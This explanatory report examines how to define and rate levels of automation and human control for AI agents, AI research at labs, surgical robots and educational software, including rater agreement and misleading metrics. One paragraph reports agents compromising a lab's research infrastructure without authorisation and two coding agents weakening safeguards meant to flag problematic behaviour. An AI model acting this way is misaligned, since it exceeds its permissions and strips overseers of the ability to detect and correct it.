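Browser agents rate highest because the user has little chance to step in. Users can't easily redirect Comet after sending a request until it finishes. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Business agents may start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody present.

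The ranges are more useful than single levels would be, but some are too wide to show whether a product is highly automated. A range of 3 to 5 includes both an agent that regularly consults its user and one that its user cannot steer. Two of the three case studies also go beyond the range for their group. Staufer and colleagues say the range for chat products is wide because one product can offer ordinary chat at Level 1 and a "deep research" mode at Levels 3 to 5. A buyer would learn more if each mode had its own level.

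The two rows for business platforms describe different tasks. In the first, a person designs an agent with some help from AI, and in the second, the finished agent does its work. A platform doesn't move from Level 1 to Level 5 the way a car's level of automation can change when its driver switches on a feature.

The researchers based the ratings on public documents, such as manuals and demonstrations, and did no experimental testing, so the ratings show what companies say their products do. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The Index can't show how common low autonomy is in the wider market, because a product had to reach at least Level 2 to qualify.

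Four of the agents can run by themselves but have no documented way for the user to stop them. Feng and colleagues' Level 5, the highest on their scale, includes an emergency switch, so an agent that actually lacked one would be beyond that level. These four agents may have a switch that the documents don't mention.

The AI Agent Index website also reports that only 4 of 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclose any safety evaluations of the agent itself. It doesn't specify which levels count as frontier, so readers can't check the count without guessing which 13 agents it includes.

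### Rival scales for agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. A coding agent whose user approves every command could be at or near the top of this scale, even though the user is closely involved at every step. The scale therefore gives a good idea of what might go wrong if the approvals failed, but not of how the user and the agent divide the work.

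*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles agents with separate scores for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is roughly how much an agent can affect its environment, which is close to what Feng and colleagues call agency.

Even researchers who know two scales can make mistakes when translating between them. Staufer and colleagues quote Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of "intermediate" autonomy, in which a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person "for critical determinations". Staufer and colleagues equate this with Level 2, where the user and the agent plan and work together. The description seems to fit Level 4 at least as well, because the user there is an approver who is involved only in consequential steps.

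Different scales also use the same names for different levels. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks "consultant" below "collaborator". Feng and colleagues rank them in the opposite order, because their names describe the user's role, while those in *Levels of AGI* describe the AI's. An AI that acts as a consultant gives advice when someone asks, whereas a user who acts as a consultant gives advice to an AI that is doing the work.

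### When AI companies would call AI research automated

AI companies pay special attention to automating AI research, because a system that could do it might help to build its own successor. AI could then improve faster than people could test it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set thresholds for this in their safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would require stronger precautions. The table paraphrases the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The companies revise these documents often, so anyone applying a threshold should name the version.

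| Company | Threshold based on doing people's work | Threshold based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI could fit about two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| OpenAI | "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024. "Critical": AI outperforms human research scientists | Also "Critical": a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
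| Google DeepMind | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

These thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's "High" is the easiest to reach because it requires only a very good assistant, and the researchers may still make every decision. Anthropic's first threshold requires AI that could replace one junior person, while Google DeepMind's requires AI that could replace whole teams, including their most experienced members. For speed, Anthropic requires roughly a doubling, OpenAI requires a fivefold increase, and Google DeepMind says "substantially" without giving a number.

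The later text of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises a difficulty with company frameworks in general that also applies to the word "fully". Suppose a Level 5 agent can earn money by itself, and a Level 4 agent can do the same once its user clicks "approve". Their risks are similar, but a test of whether the agent succeeds alone would separate them sharply. Similarly, an AI that did a junior researcher's whole job except for ten minutes of approvals a day would fall short of "fully" on a strict reading. Those ten minutes are about 2% of an eight-hour day, and removing them would barely change the AI's effect on the pace of research.

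OpenAI has a further milestone, an "automated research intern", that resembles Anthropic's first threshold. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached this goal, but that doesn't show that its system would cross Anthropic's threshold, because an entry-level researcher's job involves more than doing tasks that others have fully specified.

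### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so better agents may not explain the whole increase. For example, suppose agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing the code that runs finished models, at their August to mid-October success rates of 79% and 25%, respectively. If 40% of their tasks were monitoring, they would complete about 47% of all tasks. If researchers then raised monitoring to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 57%, even if agents got no better at either kind of work.

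The 25% counts only the complex coding tasks that agents completed without human help. The other 75%, which Udinmwen describes as failures, may include tasks that agents completed after a person stepped in. In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention. A task counts as assisted whether it needed one short correction or a researcher mostly rescued it.

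Other figures from the September report suggest different levels of automation. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Agents therefore accounted for about 76% of total working time. This share measures running time, so it grows whenever someone starts another agent. High-level planning, however, made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system.

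OpenAI's report sorts AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Agents contributed more to every phase in August than in January. Rating each phase separately would be much more informative than giving "AI research" a single rating, because running experiments can be almost fully automated while people make nearly all the decisions about what to work on.

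### Most of the code, but few of the changes

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code (the code in working systems), but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Both figures can be true because one is a share of the code and the other is a share of the changes. In a set of 100 changes of 100 lines each, AI might write 12 changes alone and 90 lines of each of the others. It would then have written 9,120 of the 10,000 lines, or 91%, but people would still have taken part in 88% of the changes. Someone could therefore call the same work highly automated by quoting the 91%, or mostly human by quoting the 88%.

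The second figure also requires little human involvement, since it counts a person who corrects one line as well as a person who designs the whole change. The share of code has the opposite weakness, because it counts every line AI types as AI's work, even when a person described that line in detail. It also leaves out review. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, but engineers had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

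When AI agents write code, reviewing it can become the slowest part of the job. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but output did not rise as much. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the code needed revision. A firm could therefore automate nearly all its code writing and still depend heavily on the people who review the code.

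This matters for the thresholds based on speed. If AI does a share a of the work instantly and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

1 / (1 − a)

Writing code might take a quarter of the time needed to improve a model. Automating it completely would then make the work only 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed, as in Anthropic's threshold, and four fifths of it to reach OpenAI's factor of five. The real calculation is messier, because people can run more experiments while agents work, and the supply of computer chips limits progress. But the simple calculation explains how Google DeepMind could report both that AI wrote most of its code and that its AI progress had not sped up significantly.

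### Which label the figures support

The table sets out the label that each figure would suggest if a rater had nothing else.

| Reported figure | What it counts | Label it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most production code at Google DeepMind | Code | High |
| 88% of code changes there needed a person | Changes with any human part | Low |
| OpenAI's agents finished 79% of monitoring tasks unaided | Tasks people handed over | High |
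| They finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | Tasks people handed over | Neither clearly high nor low |
| They finished 25% of tasks in code for running models unaided | Tasks people handed over | Low |
| OpenAI used 3.1 days of agent time per human workday | Running time | High |
| Planning was a minimal part of the agents' output | Kind of work | Low |
| Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up | Pace of progress | Below its own speed threshold |

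An outside test had similarly mixed results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models scored 65% on average against the standards the group expects of its own staff. That score measures the share of requirements met, not the share of tasks that were ready to use. For example, someone would still have to redo a chart that met most of the requirements but showed the wrong data.

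On these figures, automation can fairly be called "high" for monitoring the training runs that OpenAI's researchers hand over to agents, but not yet for AI research as a whole at either company, because people choose the research questions at OpenAI and take part in most code changes at Google DeepMind. The rating for writing code depends on whether the rater counts lines or decisions. Decisions are the better measure, for the same reasons as with any other agent.

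None of the rows measures human control, which needs separate evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. People could clearly stop the work, but they did so only after the agents had acted without authorisation. EconoTimes also reports, citing OpenAI's October incident report, that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A success rate would not reveal either event, since an agent can finish its task unaided while interfering with its supervision.

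## Check that the rating is reliable

Two people could read the same figures on OpenAI's agents and rate them differently, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. Before relying on a rating, it helps to check first whether independent raters agree on it, then whether the system behaves as they rated it, and finally whether the rating still holds after the software or its use changes. Agreement comes first because testing the system's behaviour is of little use if the raters disagree about what they are testing for.

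### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement can make a definition look clearer than it is. Suppose two raters independently label the same 100 systems.

| | Second rater: high | Second rater: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: high | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First rater: low | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raters agree on 75 systems, but they would agree on many even if they handed out these labels at random. The first rater calls 55% of the systems high and the second calls 50% high. By chance, both would say high for 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of systems and low for 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%, so chance agreement is 50%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

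kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.5 is "moderate" and "substantial" starts just above 0.6. These labels deserve little weight here, because even with 100 systems, a rough 95% confidence interval for this kappa of 0.5 runs from 0.33 to 0.67.

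Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if nearly every item gets the same label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90 of them. Chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. If both raters passed everything, kappa would be undefined, and we couldn't tell whether they can distinguish a pass from a fail. A fair test of a definition of "high" automation therefore also needs many systems with low automation, and some near the threshold.

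For scales with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a one-level disagreement less than a three-level one. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa is 0.53 without weights, 0.63 if the penalty grows in proportion to the gap, and 0.74 if it grows with the square of the gap. With only seven items, changing a single rating moves the last figure by about 0.13. Researchers should therefore report the weights and the number of items whenever they publish a kappa.

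Cohen's kappa applies only when the same two raters rate every item. For larger or changing groups of raters, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which also correct for chance agreement.

### How well raters agree on automation

Few studies have measured how well raters agree on levels of automation or autonomy. One is the trial by Cihon and colleagues, who rated agents from their code. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) had two language models assign autonomy levels to papers about AI agents for social good, using only titles and abstracts. One of the researchers then rated some of the same papers.

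*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) used what developers at Microsoft had written to classify how much autonomy they would accept from AI. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) had people and language models classify the human role in trials of medical AI.

| Study | Raters | Items | Agreement (kappa unless stated) |
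|---|---|---|---|
| Cihon and colleagues | Three researchers | 10 applications | 0.64 overall; 0.65 for human involvement, 0.47 for observability |
| Nemkova and colleagues | Two language models | 177 papers | 0.56, or 0.73 weighted |
| Nemkova and colleagues | One person against each model | 50 papers | 0.51 and 0.60 |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Two researchers | Answers from 67 developers | 0.94 weighted |
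| Woolley and colleagues | Two people and six language models | 15 trials | Average of 4.1 out of 8 on whether people oversee the AI's actions |

The developer study probably did best because its raters followed a fixed sequence of yes-or-no tests and stopped at the first one that fit. They checked whether the developer refuses all AI help, whether the AI only makes suggestions, whether someone has to approve its work before it takes effect, and whether someone can veto it afterwards. About 8% of answers fell between two levels and received a boundary label.

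A panel of three language models using the same rules agreed with the two researchers almost as well as the researchers agreed with each other. However, Choudhuri and colleagues had used the full set of answers to finalise the phrases that trigger each test, so agreement might be lower on new material. They also rated short statements of preference, which are easier to classify than a working system.

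Nemkova and colleagues interpret their lower figures as evidence that the field is ambiguous about autonomy. Short abstracts cannot fully explain these figures, since the same two models reached 0.79 on the type of agent. But the scale may be part of the cause, because it has a level called "mixed" between decision support and full autonomy, and two raters can easily disagree about what counts as mixed.

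Missing evidence was a larger problem in the clinical trials, some of which Woolley and colleagues had chosen because they were hard to classify. One trial used software to tailor letters to parents who smoked, but its record does not show whether a health professional checked them before they were sent. The two human raters chose "uncertain" more often than the language models did, although all had the same instructions. Using a model as the second rater may therefore produce confident labels where evidence is missing.

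The raters in that study nearly always agreed that the AI was "a tool", with an average of 7.6 out of 8. This agreement is weak evidence that the definition is clear, because 114 of the 120 ratings were "true".

Experts also disagree about how far AI could take over a task. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks, with at least two experts rating each one. Alpha was 0.539 for whether AI could automate the task and 0.511 for the feasible level of human involvement. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), eight language models reached 0.673 on automation potential, below the conventional 0.8 for good agreement. Both studies rated what AI could do, so agreement about systems already in use might be higher or lower.

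### What borderline cases reveal

When two raters disagree, each should report the quantity they measured along with the label. Suppose an agent handles refunds and "high" begins when it makes 60% of the decisions. If one rater counts 70% from the agent's log and the other counts 50%, the definition is badly worded, perhaps because only one of them counts choosing a letter template as a decision. If both count 58% and one says "high", they are applying different thresholds. Counts of 59% and 61% don't suggest either problem, and the raters would do better to publish the number and label the case as borderline.

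The direction of the disagreements can help explain them. If two raters measured the same thing and differed only in that the first had a lower threshold, only the first would say "high" in the disputed cases. In the worked example, the first rater alone said "high" for 15 systems and the second alone for 10. A difference in threshold can't explain both, so the raters must also be measuring differently or making mistakes.

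Merging neighbouring levels of a scale shows how much of the disagreement between raters is about the boundary between those levels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used this method on a different subject, how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Merging four categories into two raised kappa from 0.54 to 0.67, so much of the disagreement was about fine distinctions, though some remained after the merge.

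Robotic bone milling is a borderline case. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, which mills bone for joint replacements, at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4, also on a scale from 0 to 5. Both describe the same division of work, in which the surgeon approves a plan and the robot cuts while the surgeon watches.

Lee and colleagues and *Surgery 4.0* seem to differ over what the level measures. For Lee and colleagues, a Level 3 robot proposes plans that the surgeon selects or revises, and a Level 4 robot selects the best plan itself before asking for approval. *Surgery 4.0* emphasises that the robot cuts tissue without the surgeon's hand on the tool. This difference comes from the wording of the levels, so more evidence about the robot would not resolve it. It also affects Lee and colleagues' finding that no robot in their review reached Level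 4. They report no figure for agreement between raters on that finding.

### Whether the system behaves as rated

Two raters can agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same marketing claims. Presto Automation advertised "non-intervention" rates above 95% for Presto Voice, its product for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, these rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the original version of Presto's own technology, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. One executive warned colleagues in January 2023 that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

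A restaurant manager planning shifts could fairly have called the product highly automated because the restaurant's staff rarely stepped in, but an investor could not, because Presto still had to pay someone to enter each order. Warning signs include a "no intervention" rate reported without saying whose interventions were counted, and a supplier that hires more operators as its supposedly automatic product gains customers.

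Approvals can mislead in the same way, because a log records the click but not whether anyone read the request. Direct measurements of careless approval are hard to find. The closest evidence is Anthropic's data on Claude Code, which show that full automatic approval is common among experienced users. A rating based on the default setting would be wrong for any user who has switched to automatic approval. The data do not show how carefully the other users read what they approve.

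Anthropic also estimated that 73% of the tool calls it sampled from other companies' agents had a person involved in some way. This estimate is probably too high, because when Claude misclassified calls, it mostly overstated human involvement. Collecting more calls would not correct this bias.

One sign that a reviewer is approving requests without checking them is that they approve them faster than they could read them. Another is that they take no longer over harder cases. A more direct test is to include some requests that the reviewer ought to refuse. If the reviewer approves 15 out of 20 of these, the approval step stops only a quarter of such errors, and the system is much closer to acting alone than it was designed to be. The law may already treat such a system's decisions as automated.

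Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent by watching it and stepping in when necessary, so they shouldn't be required to approve every action. This is reasonable for software, where people can often test the result before releasing it. Anthropic accepts that these oversight habits may develop more slowly, or differently, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Averages can hide the runs that matter most. Someone who checked only the median turn in Claude Code would have missed the growth in the longest turns, those above the 99.9th percentile. Only one turn in a thousand is that long, but a company with 5,000 turns a day would still have about five daily.

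A small test will probably miss rare events. A sample of 100 runs has about a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand event, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 runs. Grouping the data can also remove rare uses. Anthropic's analysis leaves out groups of tasks that too few customers perform, which protects privacy but may exclude some unusually autonomous agents. A rating should therefore come with the longest runs and the least supervised ones, as well as the average.

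### When to rate again

A product can keep its name while the division of work changes. The name Presto Voice covered three different systems, and no single rating could have been right for all of them. In the original version, workers entered every order. In June 2023 Presto began to pilot a version that completed some orders by itself, and workers entered about 70% of them. Other restaurants kept the original version, and Presto's largest customer used a different company's technology.

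The US Food and Drug Administration clears most surgical robots because they are similar enough to earlier devices. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of modest changes adds up to a much more complex machine. Of the 49 robots they reviewed, 15 were first cleared before 2015 and later cleared for expanded capabilities. The review gives all versions of a robot a single rating based on its highest capability, so a hospital with an old model may own a less automated robot than the rating suggests.

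*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet settled which changes to a certified learning system require a new assessment. Hospitals can set their own rule in the meantime. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* says that "version changes cannot be silent" and recommends regression testing for each one, which means repeating earlier tests on the new version. Suppose an agent referred 10 of 100 test refunds to a clerk before an update and refers only two afterwards. It now decides 98% of the refunds itself, up from 90%, even if its name and permissions are the same.

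People may hand over more work to the same model over time, as the steady growth of the longest turns in Claude Code suggests, so a rating needs a review date even if the software stays the same. A new tool, a change in permissions or a heavier workload for the reviewer should bring that date forward.

### A record for each rating

A short record lets a second person repeat or challenge the rating. Large surveys need more detail, such as the information on legal matters, evaluation and safety in Staufer and colleagues' entries for AI agents. For clinical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the robot does, what the AI recommends, how far the work proceeds without input, and who holds authority. For one task, a record with eight entries is usually enough. The example below rates Presto's pilot version, and the threshold is the rate the company had advertised.

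| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Entering a customer's drive-through order |
| Person | Anyone who enters the order, including off-site workers |
| Conditions | Pilot version at selected restaurants, June to December 2023 |
| Measure | Share of orders that the AI completes without a person entering them |
| Threshold | High from 95%; the pilot reached about 30%, so its rating is low |
| Evidence | The SEC order, whose findings Presto neither admitted nor denied |
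| Date | 14 January 2025, when the regulator issued the order |
| Trigger for review | A new version, a new technology supplier, or a change in the share of orders that workers enter |

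## Use the definitions in human-centred AI frameworks

The record for Presto covers one system, but researchers who study human-centred AI often rate dozens at once and use the totals to describe a whole field. For example, Alfredo and colleagues took 108 papers on software for teaching and learning, such as dashboards that show teachers how a class is doing, and placed each paper's system in one of Shneiderman's four quadrants.

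| Human control | Automation | Share given in the text | Systems listed in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 47% | 51 |
| High | Low | 32% | 34 |
| Low | High | 10% | 11 |
| Low | Low | 12% | 12 |

The systems in the first two rows, 79% of the total, have high human control, and Alfredo and colleagues conclude that designers in this field already prioritise it. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they report only "some consideration of human control".

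The cautious wording is easier to defend because Alfredo and colleagues searched for terms such as "human-centred" and "co-design" and excluded studies that did not involve teachers, students or other stakeholders. The 79% therefore describes research that mostly set out to be human-centred, and the software in ordinary schools may be very different.

The placements are also uncertain, because at least three systems are in one quadrant in the text and another in the appendix. One is a dashboard prototype that researchers made by hand and showed to teachers. Alfredo and colleagues rate it low on both axes in the text and high on both in the appendix.

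When pairs of researchers chose which papers to include, they agreed with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88 on titles and abstracts, and 0.67 and 0.71 on full texts. The preprint gives no kappa for the placement of systems, so readers cannot tell whether a second team would have put them in the same quadrants.

### Why every prediction tool came out "high"

Alfredo and colleagues judged automation by a system's technical complexity and the number of stages it automates. Based on complexity, they usually rated fixed rules as "low" and AI models as "high".

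About 8% of the papers describe tools that predict how students will do, and all were classified as highly automated. Alfredo and colleagues explain that such tools need AI models to operate. The classification therefore follows from the definition and would have been the same whatever teachers did with the predictions.

The two criteria, complexity and the number of stages completed, can also conflict. A tool that predicts which students will fail a course may use a complex model, but it completes only two of the four stages, gathering and analysing information. Staff still decide what to do and then do it. A definition with two criteria needs a rule for such cases, and here complexity seems to have outweighed the number of stages.

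Complexity did not always decide the rating, however. *Making Sense of Student Success and Risk through Unsupervised Machine Learning*, by Al-Doulat, Nur and colleagues, describes an "interactive AI system" for academic advisers. It uses k-means clustering, a machine-learning method that groups similar cases. Alfredo and colleagues list it as low automation. They may have had a good reason, but the appendix gives only a quadrant for each paper, so a second rater cannot check their reasoning.

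### Three systems scored again

Rating the same systems by who chooses and carries out the action gives different results. In the table below, automation is high if the software acts without waiting for approval, which is level 6 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's list. Human control is high if a person can change or stop the action before it takes effect.

| System | Who chooses and carries out the action | Placement in the review | New placement |
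|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning reports for guidance counsellors | The counsellor decides whether and how to help a student | High automation, low control | Low automation, high control |
| Classroom tool that makes recommendations to the teacher | The teacher accepts or rejects each recommendation | High on both | Low automation, high control |
| Automated essay scoring | The software chooses the score and gives it to the student | High automation, low control | Unchanged |

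*Guidance Counselor Reports of the ASSISTments College Prediction Model (ACPM)*, by Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues, describes the early-warning reports. The software that produces them learns from past students' data, and counsellors cannot change the reports' settings. If the task is producing a report, the original placement on the chart is right, because the software does all the work and the counsellor has no say. If the task is helping a student, the reports move to the opposite corner, because the counsellor makes every decision.

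Alfredo and colleagues contrast these reports with another prediction tool, which they rate high on both axes because teachers can adjust its model and how it presents results. This gives teachers more control over the prediction. But staff are equally free to decide what happens to the student in both cases, and parents would probably care more about that.

The classroom tool drops to low automation because nothing happens until the teacher agrees. The essay scorer's level of automation does not change. If teachers could correct a score before it counted towards a grade, human control over grading would be high, though the software would still do all the scoring.

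The new definition can also raise a rating. Suppose a maths program moves students to the next unit when they get eight out of ten answers right. Its technical complexity is low because it follows a fixed rule, but it selects and carries out the move without human approval.

A social robot for classrooms, studied by Ekstrom and Pareto, is harder to place under either definition. Alfredo and colleagues put it in the quadrant for high automation and low control because it was meant to run by itself in lessons. Elsewhere they cite the same study as an example of research in which people secretly operate the robot and students fully control the conversation. The intended design and the version tested need separate ratings because the robot the students met had little automation.

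About 26 of the 51 systems that are high on both axes are dashboards, and they make up 24% of all the papers. If all of these dashboards only inform teachers or students, who then decide what to do, re-scoring them would shrink that group to 25 systems, or from 47% of the papers to 23%. The true change would probably be smaller, because the review's categories overlap and some dashboards may belong to tutoring software that also acts.

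### Are the two axes independent?

The review also allows a rough test of Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control can vary separately. In the appendix, 51 of the 62 highly automated systems (82%) have high human control, as do 34 of the 46 systems with low automation (74%). This difference could easily be due to chance, so you can predict very little about a system's human control from its level of automation.

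This seems to support two separate axes, but the result depends on the definition of automation. If the 26 dashboards are counted as low automation, high human control becomes less common among highly automated systems (25 of 36, or 69%) than among the others (60 of 72, or 83%). This calculation reclassifies only the dashboards, and a full re-scoring would reclassify other systems too. Still, the same papers could suggest that automation goes with slightly more human control or slightly less.

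Researchers can't settle the question with statistics unless they agree on what the axes mean. The table below combines two meanings of automation with two meanings of human control.

| "High automation" means | "High human control" means | Can both be high? |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes few of the decisions | The user makes most of the decisions | No |
| The user makes few of the decisions | The user can change or stop the result | Yes, as long as the user rarely does so |
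| The machine does most of the work | The user makes most of the decisions | Yes, if deciding is a small part of the work |
| The machine does most of the work | The user can change or stop the result | Yes, and this is common |

The table has a "no" because the user's and the machine's shares of the decisions cannot both be above one half. If the user makes a share u of the decisions, the machine makes 1 − u.

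If automation means the absence of user involvement, a camera becomes less automated each time a photographer taps the screen to correct the focus, although it does as much of the focusing as before. So even if control means a power that the user may never exercise, a system can combine high automation with high control only while the user leaves that control unused.

Shneiderman would probably answer critics of the two axes with his lift and camera, which fit the last row of the table.

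ZoomSense, software that monitors group work in online classes, is a similar example from the review. Alfredo and colleagues rate an early version high on automation and low on control. Its developers later added a dashboard that lets teachers choose which questions about the class to ask without having to take over the analysis. Alfredo and colleagues rate that version high on both.

However, a teacher can run out of time to check a machine's work, just as the employee reviewing loan decisions did. If a tool proposes a new activity for each of 30 students every five minutes, the teacher has ten seconds to approve each one and no time to teach.

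Human control can therefore shrink as automation grows, even under definitions that put the two on separate axes. A chart that presents the axes as independent should show how much work the person is supervising.

### "Ultimate authority" in a later framework

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the introduction to a handbook on the subject, Xu (2026) contrasts AI with older kinds of automation. According to Xu, older automation, such as lifts and washing machines, needs someone to start it and always requires human intervention. AI systems such as chatbots, automated vehicles and service robots can learn, adapt and sometimes act on their own initiative.

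This contrast is a poor guide to levels of automation, because Xu's two groups differ mainly in technique and capability. As the ALFUS group pointed out, a washing machine needs no human help during a wash. Human intervention is "always required" only if loading the machine and pressing the start button count. Some lifts move empty cars to floors where passengers are likely before anyone presses a button, while a basic chatbot does nothing until someone writes to it.

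Xu also treats human control differently from Shneiderman. In Xu's framework, a person and an AI system form a joint system in which both perceive, interpret and predict, but the person leads and keeps "ultimate authority". Every design therefore requires high human control, and only the amount of automation varies.

This requirement avoids the argument about independent axes but is hard to check. Suppose software sets students' grades and a head teacher can overturn any grade at the end of the year. The head teacher formally has ultimate authority, but by then a student may have lost a place on a course because of a wrong grade. A usable version of the requirement would specify who can overrule the software, which decisions this covers, and how long the person has before a decision takes effect.

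Clearer terms would also separate Xu's claim that AI cannot replace people in many applications from the accompanying claim that people must keep the final decision. Better models could make the first claim false, because it is about capability. The second is about who should be in charge, so someone could hold it even if AI outperformed people at the task.

Xu wants AI to be both a tool and a possible collaborator, but accepts as valid Shneiderman's concern that talk of human-AI teams could weaken human oversight. A definition of levels cannot settle this dispute, but it can let people rate a system without taking a side. Software that waits for approval before acting is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list whether its designers call it a tool or a teammate.

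In a report on digital education, the OECD (2021) describes SAE's levels of automation for cars and notes that the boundary between AI and human judgement shifts in systems that combine them. For example, a tutoring program might choose every exercise until a student fails three in a row, and then call the teacher. Automation is high before the call and low afterwards, so an average would not describe either part of the lesson. A framework for classrooms would need a rating for each situation and a rule for what triggers the change.

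### The case for clearer definitions

Clearer definitions would turn general advice into designs that researchers can test. Alfredo and colleagues recommend that highly automated systems let teachers and students adjust their settings. A designer could follow this sensible advice by adding a settings menu that teachers and students never use.

A more precise recommendation would compare two versions of the same tool. In one, the software regroups students after 30 seconds unless the teacher objects, and in the other it waits for the teacher's approval. Both versions make the same proposals, including 20 that are deliberately poor. If teachers stop 11 of the poor proposals by objecting and 18 by withholding approval, requiring approval has prevented seven more mistakes. A school could then weigh this against the extra time teachers spent approving good proposals. Researchers could repeat the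 test in another school, but they could not test an instruction to "balance" automation and control in this way.

Shared definitions would also make existing studies easier to compare. Alfredo and colleagues found four studies in which people trusted automated results and four in which they were less trusting. Learners in one study trusted automated feedback more than feedback from other students, while teachers in another trusted an AI system less than advice from colleagues or experts. The studies asked different people and compared AI with different alternatives, and the systems may have left different decisions to people. If each study had recorded which decisions the software made, a reviewer could check whether trust falls when software acts without approval.

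Other findings in the review also depend on the quadrants. Teachers, students and other stakeholders actively influenced the design of about 60% of the systems with high control and high automation, compared with 41% of those with high control and low automation. This difference may not show that designers consult people more when they use advanced automation, because many of the systems in the first group could move to the second under a different definition of automation. Someone would have to repeat the comparison before relying on it.

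### What a precise level can leave out

Exact definitions can make a rating look more certain than it is. With 108 papers, each one accounts for almost 1% of the total, so the difference between 11% and 12% in the smallest groups depends on how a single paper is rated. Reporting these shares to a decimal place would add no useful information.

Random labelling errors, however, distort the totals less than a flawed definition does. If raters mislabelled the automation level of one in ten systems at random, about six of the 62 high systems would be rated low and about five of the 46 low ones would be rated high. The totals would barely change, although about 11 systems would have the wrong label. A flawed definition tends to push similar systems in the same direction, as it may have done with the dashboards. Publishing the uncertainty in a rating is therefore a better response to false precision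 than leaving "high" undefined.

A more serious risk is that designers treat a level as a target. Alfredo and colleagues suggest using the chart to move systems step by step from low on both axes to high on both. Under their definition of automation, the school that replaced its answer-key program with a neural network would have moved closer to this goal. Defining automation by the work done would fix this, but it wouldn't show that more automation is desirable. Some teachers may want to plan lessons themselves, as Shneiderman's pianists want to play the piano.

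More human control is not always better. Teachers who used the classroom tool felt responsible for decisions they made with its help, which Alfredo and colleagues warn may be an extra burden. They also cite Ooge and colleagues, who argue that giving learners control over recommendations does not necessarily increase their trust. A framework that counted only the controls on the screen would leave out how control affects teachers' sense of responsibility and learners' trust.

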